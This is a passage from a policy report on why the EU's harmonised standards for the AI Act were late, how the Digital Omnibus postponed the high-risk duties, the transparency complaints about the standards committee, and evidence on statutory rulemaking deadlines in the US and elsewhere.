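4. The committee revises the draft, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
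5. The Commission checks whether the standard meets the legal requirements it is supposed to cover.
6. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider who follows the standard is treated as meeting the duties it covers unless an authority proves otherwise. Providers can show compliance without following the standard, but the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith describes that route as more complex and costly.

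The European Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards fail. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it said it was not planning to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### From Article 9 to the draft on risk

Article 9 of the AI Act covers risk management for high-risk systems. The "provider", usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must look for foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. It must reduce those risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Act gives no figure for what counts as acceptable.

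In 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wrote in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that the standard should set clear requirements for the process and its outcomes, but did not have to prescribe particular safeguards for every system. The JRC said providers should have to show through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their safeguards work.

The committee produced a 71-page draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026). Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the draft, its managers first adopt a policy for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the company turns that policy into written criteria. Its staff then describe what the software is for and how customers might misuse it, for instance by rejecting everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications.

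Next, the staff look for hazards. If the company trained the software on past hiring decisions that favoured men, qualified women may miss out on interviews. The staff estimate how likely and how severe that harm is, and compare the result with the company's criteria. If the risk is too high, they change the data or the design and verify that the change worked. They then judge the risk that remains, both from each hazard and overall. Once the software is on sale, the company collects information about its use and acts on new problems.

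An annex covers fundamental rights, including how to set criteria for interfering with them. It is "informative", which means it offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission makes its request, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
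| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request and sets a new deadline |
| 31 August 2025 | The second deadline passes |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC agree on measures to speed up the work |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

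The second deadline was unrealistic when it was set. Euronews (2025) reported in April that CEN and CENELEC expected the work to continue into 2026. In June, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) nonetheless requested all of it by 31 August, less than ten weeks away. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) reports that the committee's secretariat told member states in September that the new deadline was August 2026. That date contradicts the Commission's text, but it was closer to what the committee could achieve.

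CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took in October 2025 to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. First, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. Second, a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

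ISO's care robot group delayed its standard to hold a second vote on the rewritten text. JTC 21 may instead publish text that national bodies have already criticised and correct it later. Companies would have something to work from, but if the Commission cites the first version, any mistakes in it will have legal effect until a corrected version replaces it.

The quality management standard may not have needed the shortcut. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists it at the close of a formal approval vote in June. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July, more than 14 months after the original deadline, and the Commission took another three months to cite it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

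EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The system concerns a company's internal organisation, such as how it documents its work and controls changes to its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates in saying that the standard "changes everything", because a provider that follows it is presumed to meet Article 17 but gets no such presumption about whether its software is accurate, secure or safe.

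### The unfinished standards

The dates in the table come from three mid-2026 catalogue entries by iTeh Standards, *AI Risk Management*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. Dates for the other drafts come from a July 2026 list by Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). In October, European Parliament Research still described every standard except the one on quality management as under development.

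| Subject of the request | Main draft | Latest recorded stage | Forecast publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026 | March 2027 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026 | January 2027 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (three subjects) | prEN 18229 | Enquiry on part 1 opened 28 May 2026 | May 2027 for part 1 |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development | None given |
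| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development | None given |
| Robustness | No major draft with this title | Unclear | None given |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development | None given |

A draft outside the Luxembourg list may deal with robustness, because the list covers only major drafts and the committee had 35 items in development. It is also unclear how much of prEN 18229 the enquiry covered, because the risk draft of May 2026 describes part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together, while Luxembourg's July list gives each subject its own part.

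CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced whether the risk draft passed its enquiry. Finland's national comment round closed on 9 July, according to SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), but Germany took comments on a bilingual edition until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the result is positive, the draft can go to publication without a formal vote. If it is negative, the March 2027 forecast will be hard to meet.

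Even the current forecasts leave companies little time. If the Commission again needs three months between adoption and citation, it will cite the risk standard around the end of June 2027, five months before the first high-risk duties apply in December. Part 1 of prEN 18229 would follow in late August. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI and concluded that companies need at least 12 months to implement the standards. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI association, so he has an interest in the outcome. But even if the estimate is somewhat high, companies would still be short of time.

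The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, before the forecast date for the risk standard. The Commission extended the expiry date once, in 2025, and may have to do so again.

### Where the time went

Most of the delay to the risk standard came before its enquiry opened. DIN's *AI Risk Management*, a German project page, dates the start of the project to 9 April 2024, almost eleven months after the Commission's request. Another 25 months passed before the enquiry opened. If CEN and CENELEC publish the standard in March 2027, the enquiry and everything after it will have taken less than a quarter of the total time. Skipping the formal vote therefore shortens a part of the process that caused little of the delay. The small drafting group was meant to speed up the earlier work, which caused more of it.

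Part of the early delay came from disagreement over what to write. The JRC reported in 2024 that the committee had often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope, "testing the limits of decision-making processes". The committee could not simply adopt international standards, because most of these protect the organisation that uses AI, while the AI Act is concerned with the people affected by it. With a hiring program, for example, the employer might risk a lawsuit or a bad hire, but the Act is concerned with the risk that an applicant is turned down because of a disability.

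The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within organisations, as the quality management standard for Article 17 because it had a different purpose and defined "risk" differently from the Act. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that by September 2024 the committee had also declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies. Writing its own texts let the committee follow the Act more closely, but it had to do more of the work from scratch.

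Some subjects had no accepted practice to write down. The Commission's request defines "state of the art" as a stage of technical capability based on consolidated findings and accepted in the field as good practice. Engineers have had a few years to reach such agreement about large language models, compared with decades for brakes. The JRC noted that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

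Standards for protecting fundamental rights are harder still to write. The draft on risk uses a method from product safety standards, which estimates how likely and how severe an injury is. But experts who agree that a broken arm is worse than a bruise may not agree on how severe it is to lose one interview unfairly, or whether a thousand small unfairnesses add up to a large one, and more testing would not settle these questions.

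The Commission also set demanding requirements for the drafts. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. Under the checklist for these reviews, tests must be reproducible and wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Those requirements are sensible for a text that will have legal effect, but they are difficult to meet where there is no agreed test.

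JTC 21's size and its experts' inexperience slowed agreement. The committee has drawn the widest participation in the history of European AI standards, with representatives from more than 20 countries. Its secretariat told member states that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. In March 2025 the committee issued a health and safety paper with tips for coping with stress from heavy workloads, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025). The committee seems to have had many participants but too few who could turn long discussions into usable text, which would explain why CEN and CENELEC gave six drafts to a small group.

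The unfinished law is a weaker explanation for the delay. The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the AI Act reached its final form and later had to update the request to match, but the update did not change the standards' scope or technical content. If the committee had waited for the final text, it would have had only nine months before the first deadline. The draft standard on risk also did not reach its enquiry until 21 months after the Act entered into force.

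The order in which the standards are arriving supports the view that a lack of existing practice was the main cause of the delay. The quality management standard came first, and companies had used quality management systems long before the AI Act. The cybersecurity standard is forecast next, and the JRC expected the committee to reuse some controls from an established family of international standards. The risk management standard, which includes new material on fundamental rights, is due later. The same committee is writing all three for the same law, so its size and the law's timing cannot explain why some are arriving later than others. Three standards are a small sample, though, and the committee may have put more effort into the ones it expected to finish.

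### Late standards for radios and cement

EU standards have been late for simpler products too. The Radio Equipment Directive covers devices that send or receive radio signals, such as phones and wireless baby monitors. According to adamleonsmith, no harmonised standard existed for some of its cybersecurity duties until EN 18031 became one in 2025. Nearly all manufacturers therefore had to plan to pay an outside organisation, called a "notified body", to assess their products. With a harmonised standard, they could have done the assessment themselves.

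The radio case resembles the AI Act because the law added software duties to an area where standards writers had little to build on. But the revision of the European cement standard, EN 197-1, has also been under way for more than a decade, although cement is an old material and raises no questions about discrimination. The procedure can therefore be slow even when the engineering is familiar, so novelty cannot fully explain why European standards are late. A late revision usually does less harm than a late first standard, however, because companies can keep using the old version.

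The newsletter also mentions delays to standards for medical devices and machinery, and concludes that the AI Act fits a "well-established pattern". These delays gave the Commission reason to expect trouble when it allowed 23 months, but a list of late standards can't show how common lateness is, because it leaves out those that arrived on time.

### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The group argued that rules with this legal status should not come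 from a committee whose members and minutes are secret.

The group wanted the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants name the clients they represent
- release minutes and working documents
- improve the balance between companies and the rest of society

It said that a few large companies, especially big technology firms, dominated the work.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that the court's ruling on public access did not extend to drafts or minutes, because only a cited standard has legal effect. It added that releasing this material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members. It did not have a list of the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

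The Commission answered the charge of corporate dominance by citing a questionnaire that the committee launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the members. The Commission also argued that writing technical standards requires industry's knowledge, and that companies are the main users of those standards.

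The questionnaire is weak evidence against the complaint. The Commission admitted that it had no official statistics. The "independents" may also include consultants, and the group wanted to know who their clients were. A count of members is also a poor measure of influence. A company that pays several specialists to attend every meeting can shape a text far more than a charity whose one expert comes when time allows. Kilian and colleagues heard a related complaint from businesses, and found that an imbalance of influence puts start-ups and smaller companies at a disadvantage.

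Smaller firms, consumers and workers do have some representation. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU also gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but these sums must cover their work on all standards, not just those for AI.

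The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied with the Commission's answer. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest in access also covered minutes and lists of participants.

In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the European Commission. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency. The title of her office's announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026),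 emphasised her suggestions.

Wider participation probably slows the work, as the committee's secretariat acknowledged, but transparency need not. Publishing a list of experts and their employers would take an official a few days and would not add anyone to the meetings. Transparency has mattered more since October 2025, because a small group now finishes the most delayed drafts and outsiders have less opportunity to change the text before it takes effect.

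### What a finished risk standard would settle

The draft on risk requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose two companies sell hiring software. The first allows qualified women to be up to 2 percentage points less likely to get an interview than equally qualified men, and the second allows up to 10 points. Among 10,000 qualified women, up to 200 would lose an interview because of the first company's software and up to 1,000 because of the second's. Both companies could still carry out every step in the draft, from the policy to the monitoring after sale.

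The second company would face some limits on the number it could choose. The draft tells providers to take the state of the art into account, and an annex gives guidance on the evidence behind their criteria. Laws against discrimination also still apply, whatever the company writes in its risk file. But if the state of the art is unsettled, it gives a reviewer little basis for rejecting 10 points and accepting 2.

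A good argument for leaving the number out is that the same standard has to cover software that ranks job applicants and software that helps run a power grid, and no single level of risk makes sense for both. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, also leaves acceptable risk levels to the manufacturer. Later standards for particular uses could add figures once enough experience justifies them. The care robot group similarly published its standard without force limits for frail people.

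A finished standard would still remove much of a careful company's uncertainty about what Article 9 requires. Companies would know which analyses to carry out and which records to keep, and inspectors could check the file for missing steps. The Commission may yet ask for more before it cites the standard, because under its own checklist a standard should not leave room for arbitrary choices.

Nevada's legislature left the meaning of "safe" to its motor vehicle department, which looked to the federal regulator. The EU's legislators similarly left the hardest decision, how much risk is "acceptable", to be worked out in standards. If the Commission accepts the draft in its present form, the company that sells the product will make that decision. An authority that thought the company had accepted too much risk would then have to overcome the presumption of conformity without an official figure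 to cite.

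## Should legal duties wait until the standards are ready?

The AI Act as passed required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026, whether or not a standard existed. In July 2026, with that date days away and no standard yet cited, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act to move the deadline to 2 December 2027. The lack of standards was a good reason to postpone duties that depend on an outside assessor, but a much weaker reason to postpone those that need no standard, such as telling job applicants that software is helping to judge them.

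### What a company could do without standards

The Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. The first is AI used for listed purposes, including hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. The duties for this group were due to apply in August 2026. The second is AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, which have their own EU safety laws. The duties for that group were due to apply on 2 August 2027.

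A provider could have met either date without a harmonised standard, because these standards are voluntary. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its staff would work out what each article of the Act requires and choose their own tests for accuracy and bias. They could borrow methods from existing international standards. They would record the results in technical documentation, which has to demonstrate that the system complies. No outside body has to approve hiring software. But the company would have no presumption of conformity, so if an authority questioned its tests, the company would have to show they were good enough.

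The lack of standards is a bigger problem for some manufacturers. Some product safety laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds high-risk AI to such a product keeps that option only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements. Until those exist, it has to use a notified body. Providers of biometric systems face a similar rule. EU countries had also been slow to designate notified bodies, so a company might have needed a certificate that nobody could yet issue.

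### Guidelines and common specifications

The Act gives the Commission two ways to help when standards are late. The stronger is to write its own common specifications, which it may do if, for example, CEN and CENELEC refuse its request or miss the deadline. A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard.

Despite the missed deadlines, the Commission still had no plans in February 2026 to write its own specifications. Writing them might not have been much faster, because its officials would have had no more accepted practice to draw on than the standards committee had, and fewer specialists.

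Guidelines are easier to produce than standards but have less legal effect. They explain how the Commission reads the law, but a court may read it differently, and they create no presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which became the Digital Omnibus, listed a dozen sets of guidelines in preparation, covering questions such as which systems count as high-risk, how to apply the technical requirements, and when a change to a system is big enough to trigger new duties.

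The final law set deadlines for some of this guidance. The Commission must explain by 1 August 2027 how companies can combine the AI Act with product safety laws. It must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. A company selling hiring software would get that template three months before its duties begin.

### The proposal for a flexible start date

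In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the start date depend on a decision it would issue once "adequate measures in support of compliance" existed. Duties would start six months after the decision for the listed uses and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If no decision came in time, the duties would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

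Suppose the Commission had made its declaration on 15 January 2027:

| | Start under the declaration | Final date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software and other listed uses | 15 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | About four and a half months earlier |
| AI in regulated products | 15 January 2028 | 2 August 2028 | About six and a half months earlier |

A declaration in September 2027 would not have brought the duties forward, because both waiting periods would have ended after the final dates. The Commission would have had to make the declaration before 2 June 2027 for the listed uses and before 2 August 2027 for products.

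The proposal did not require the standards to be finished. The "measures" could include common specifications or guidelines, so the Commission might have started the duties based on guidelines it had written itself. The proposal also left "adequate" undefined. A company that disagreed with the Commission's judgement would have had good reason to challenge the decision in court, which could have made the start date even less certain.

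### Why Parliament and the Council fixed the dates

Parliament and the Council kept the Commission's final dates but removed the trigger. Two parliamentary committees voted for this by 101 to 9 on 18 March 2026 because they wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament agreed by 569 votes to 45 on 26 March, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed to the same dates that month, according to the CADE Project's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*.

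The case for fixed dates is strong. Under the proposal, a company selling hiring software might have had only six months' notice, but Kilian and colleagues thought companies needed twelve. The final law gave companies sixteen extra months.

Removing the trigger probably did not delay the duties either. The Commission might not cite the first part of the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight until late August 2027. If it had waited for that standard before making its declaration, the final dates would have applied anyway. The duties would have started earlier only if the Commission had relied on guidelines or an incomplete set of standards.

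The Commission had not published an impact assessment, arguing that its amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, points out that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment whenever it has alternatives to choose from. Parliament and the Council then picked a different option, which suggests that the Commission did have alternatives to compare.

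Companies also learned late that the postponement was certain. Parliament gave its final approval in June, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to European Parliament Research. The law was signed on 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to apply. Careful companies had to prepare before then, so they had probably already spent some of the money the postponement was meant to save.

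The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use the ones written for the AI Act, so they also depend on those delayed standards.

### Systems already on the market

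The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. They have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the date may, according to the European Union's amending law, go on selling others with no new duties as long as the design stays the same.

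When legislators moved the start date, they moved the cut-off for this exemption too. The table shows the effect on hiring software sold to private employers:

| History of the software | Under the original Act | Under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| On sale since 2025, never significantly changed | Exempt | Exempt |
| On sale since 2025, redesigned in March 2027 | Must comply from the redesign | Exempt until a significant change after the new date |
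| First sold in March 2027 | Must comply from the first sale | Exempt until a significant change after the new date |
| First sold in January 2028 | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply from the first sale |

The postponement gives companies sixteen extra months. It also exempts software launched or redesigned during those months from the duties until its next significant change, which may be years away. The exemption covers employers who use the software as well.

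A company with a nearly finished product now has a reason to sell one copy before 2 December 2027. Afterwards it has a reason to avoid significant changes, possibly including one that would make the software fairer. Many companies revise their software too often to stay exempt for long, but much depends on what counts as "significant", and therefore on the Commission's planned guidelines on modifications. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

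### Are duties without standards unworkable?

The Commission argued for postponement because the lack of standards, guidance and national authorities put the duties' effective start at risk and would raise costs too much. Business groups mostly agreed but wanted different dates. Niestadt reports that the telecommunications associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a start one year after the standards were in place. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the date tied to both standards and official guidance. CCIA Europe, a technology association, preferred fixed dates. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, supported tying the duties to the standards.

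ANEC (2025), the consumer organisation that takes part in writing the standards, argued against waiting for them. It said that the Act's obligations were clear enough to act on, that companies were used to working under laws whose standards change over time, and that standards should "complement, not postpone" enforcement.

ANEC is right about the law, since the Act never made its duties conditional on standards. Whether a company can comply in practice depends on the duty. If a manufacturer needs a certificate and no notified body can issue one, the duty keeps the product off the market, however safe it is. This is the "barred until rules exist" default, although legislators had not chosen it. To address this problem, the Digital Omnibus also allows notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in those products under certain conditions, provided they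 apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The argument is weaker for hiring software, which doesn't need a certificate. Its provider would still have had to guess how much testing was enough, which would have been hard for a small firm without specialist lawyers. But the standard on risk will not end the guesswork, because its current draft sets no acceptable level of risk.

Other duties do not depend on a standard. Employers who use high-risk AI at work must tell their staff beforehand, and must tell applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them. An employer can inform applicants with a paragraph in the job advertisement. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties along with the rest. Legislators could have let them start in August 2026 and postponed only the duties that needed technical support. Employers would still have had to work out whether their software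 counted as high-risk, but that is usually clear for a program that ranks job applicants.

Raposo objects to the postponement for the opposite reason, because it leaves in place demands she considers excessive. The final law lightened some duties, for example by letting more small firms use simplified quality management, but it kept most of the requirements for high-risk systems. Both her criticism and ANEC's imply that the calendar was the wrong thing to change.

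### Does waiting reward delay?

If legal duties wait for a standard, a company that dislikes those duties has a reason to delay the standard, for instance by submitting long comments or reopening settled questions. ANEC came close to making this accusation when it said it had seen "obfuscation" about how experts should draft the standards, as well as a lack of understanding and inefficient management.

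ANEC's account is somewhat credible because it took part in the process, but it named no companies and described no incidents. The order in which the standards are arriving suggests that the delay came more from a lack of existing practice. Some participants, including small firms that could not afford to work out the requirements themselves, also wanted the standards quickly. Deliberate stalling may have added some time, but there is little evidence that it was the main reason the standards are late.

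The Commission's proposal would have limited the reward for delay, because the duties would have started on the final dates regardless of the committee's progress. Fixed dates reduce that reward further, since finishing a standard early no longer brings the duties forward. Delay now mostly hurts the companies that have to comply, which gives industry a better reason to help finish the standards.

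That works only if companies believe the dates will hold. Legislators have already postponed them once because the standards were late, so a company might reasonably expect another postponement. The Digital Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a second postponement by late March 2027 for it to take effect before December. The risk management standard is also due in March, so if it is late, the Commission will come under pressure to act almost immediately.

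The law also requires the Commission to ask the standards organisations "without undue delay" for further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. These are supposed to build on the AI Act's own standards, most of which are unfinished. The preamble says the Commission should have support ready in good time to avoid further delays, but it sets no penalty if the Commission fails. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

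A provider that paid for testing in time for August 2026 now competes with rivals that spent nothing on it and can sell untested products for another sixteen months. Those products may stay exempt afterwards. The early provider still has better evidence to show customers, but it is unlikely to start so early next time.

### What applicants and borrowers lose

Job applicants and borrowers have some protection even without the high-risk duties. Discrimination is illegal whether a person or a program makes the decision, and data protection law restricts important decisions made entirely by machine. The AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025.

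These laws mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong. A woman whose application never reaches a recruiter sees only a rejection email. She doesn't know how the software ranked the men who applied, and she would probably need evidence from thousands of applications to show a pattern. The AI Act requires the provider to look for that pattern before selling the software and to keep records that an authority can inspect, but she loses those protections during the delay.

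Nobody knows how many people this will affect, but a hypothetical example shows why the exemption matters as well as the postponement. Suppose a new program goes on sale in August 2026 and screens 300,000 applicants a year. It unfairly rejects one in every 200, and the Act's checks would have prevented half of those rejections. By December 2027, it has unfairly rejected 2,000 people, 1,000 of whom the checks would have protected. If the exemption then applies, another 750 avoidable rejections follow each year until the company makes a significant change to the program. After sixteen months, the exemption has led to another 1,000 avoidable rejections, as many as the postponement did.

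According to Niestadt, the Commission expected the new timetable to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It expected the Act's effect on fundamental rights to stay the same, because the requirements and the range of systems they covered would be largely unchanged. That reasoning leaves out the effect of the delay, since a requirement that starts later protects fewer people. Because existing systems are exempt, the loss of protection continues even after the requirement starts.

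Banks use AI to judge who can repay a loan, so they were among those who gained from the extra time. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that they welcomed it. The duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August 2026, more than a year before banks had to meet the Act's duties on AI that scores loan applications.

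BEUC, a European consumer organisation, opposed the delay. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing problems with the Act's introduction but objected to parts of the proposal. The objections that Niestadt lists concern changes other than the delay, including a plan to end the public registration of systems whose providers had decided they were not high-risk. Legislators restored that registration in a simpler form, which lets outsiders find companies that may have exempted themselves too easily.

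### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado postponed a similar law even though there were already standards it could cite. Its Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. These duties were to start on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026, after failing to agree on changes to the law's content.

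As passed, the Colorado law referred companies to two existing documents, ISO/IEC 42001 and a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company had a defence if it followed one of them and found and corrected its own violations. Missing standards did not cause the law's first postponement. Colorado's method avoids a long wait, but it relies on general documents that were not written for the law. The European Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly for that reason.

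South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines under the law for at least a year. Companies therefore had legal duties from the first day, with time to correct mistakes before facing fines.

The EU could also have applied the duties for hiring and credit software on the original date and suspended only the fines. Software launched in 2027 would then have had to comply from its first sale, instead of gaining an exemption that could last for years. Some companies would have ignored the duties until fines became possible, so applicants would have had less protection than under the original Act. But employers would have had to tell people about the software, and authorities could have asked providers for their test results. Suspending fines would not have helped manufacturers that need a notified body's certificate before they can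 sell, so their products would still have needed a later date.

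## What gets the delegated rules written?

Legislatures usually try to prevent late rules by putting a deadline in the statute. Researchers have found that US agencies miss more than half of these deadlines, and that a deadline brings a rule forward by only about 100 days on average. Deadlines work much better when the law also sets out what happens if the agency is late, as a 1984 hazardous-waste law did. But a deadline can't settle a technical dispute, which helps explain why Germany wrote its rules for driverless vehicles in eleven months without one, while the US missed its deadline for rules on long-distance drone flights.

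### How often American agencies meet a deadline

Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, assembled the first large dataset on administrative deadlines. About 8% of the federal rulemakings they examined had a statutory deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018), they found that agencies met the deadline in only 27% of cases between 1988 and 2003. Wu (2025) reports in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* that the average rule came 386 days after its deadline, and the average "significant" rule 508 days after. Deadlines still shortened rulemakings by about 100 days, when the average one lasted 511.

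Later figures are better but still poor. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, written for the R Street Institute, examined 2,684 deadlines from 1995 to 2014 and found that agencies met 47%. Part of the improvement may come from Atherley counting temporary rules as finished ones. The Department of Transportation, which contains both NHTSA and the aviation regulator, met about 40% of its 307 deadlines.

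Congress deserves some of the blame for late rules, because many statutory deadlines allow between 12 and 24 months and an average rulemaking takes about that long. Even an agency that works at a normal pace will often be late. The Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, called for more than 400 rules within a year. By May 2023, almost thirteen years after it passed, agencies had written 224. Atherley found that agencies met over 70% of the deadlines that fell in 2000 but less than 35% of those in 2011, when many deadlines from Dodd-Frank and a large health care law fell due.

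Some rules never arrive at all. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, traced what happened to 390 statutes that gave rule-making power to the US Department of the Interior between 1947 and 1987. Only 41% had produced even one final rule by 1990. The wording of the delegation made a large difference:

| Wording | Statutes | Produced at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| The department must make a rule | 72 | 63% |
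| The department may make a rule | 318 | 36% |

Nevada's legislature likewise changed "shall" to "may" in 2017. The Interior figures suggest that such a change matters. Even so, the department issued no rule under more than a third of the statutes that required one.

Deadlines seemed to help as well. In one statistical model, a deadline multiplied the odds of a rule by about 2.4. That estimate is shaky because only 27 of the statutes had deadlines and the result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The data also come from a single department and are more than 35 years old.

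Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, help reconcile the findings. Over a ten-year period, agencies were more likely to finish a proposed rule if it had a statutory deadline, but they finished such rules later than they had publicly forecast. Deadlines may therefore do more to stop agencies from abandoning rules than to make them finish on time. MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, found that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and that deadlines add to this effect. They attribute the faster pace to the majority wanting its policies in force before it loses an election.

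### What agencies give up to save time

Agencies under a deadline more often issue an "interim final rule", which usually takes effect before the public has commented on it. To skip the comments, an agency must show "good cause". A deadline alone is not good cause, but courts have accepted very tight deadlines combined with complicated statutes. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in August 2026 that agencies cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed from 2013 to January 2025.

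Skipping comments is especially risky for a technical standard, because outsiders often know of problems the drafters missed. The comments on Japan's care robot standard led to "massive" changes. An agency that had published before taking comments would have had to correct its standard after companies had built products to fit it.

Gersen and O'Connell point out that an agency with a fixed number of staff can meet one deadline by taking people off other work. A rule that Congress considers urgent may then be finished on time while a more useful one is delayed. Counting missed deadlines does not reveal this delay, because most rules have no deadline.

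### What a court can do about a late rule

Anyone harmed by a delay can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. The Congressional Research Service explains that the plaintiff must identify a specific action that the law requires. In 2016 a court rejected a claim that the federal fisheries service had failed to protect river herring, because the statute said only that the government "may" prepare a plan for them.

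No statute orders NHTSA to set a standard for how well an automated car must drive, so a court could not order it to write one. A safety group could petition for one and sue if NHTSA never replied, but the agency could refuse the petition, and courts rarely overturn such refusals.

If the law requires a rule but gives no date, most courts weigh six considerations from a 1984 case known as *TRAC*:

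- how long the agency has taken, judged by a "rule of reason"
- any timetable that Congress has indicated
- whether the delay endangers health or only costs money
- what other work the agency would have to put off
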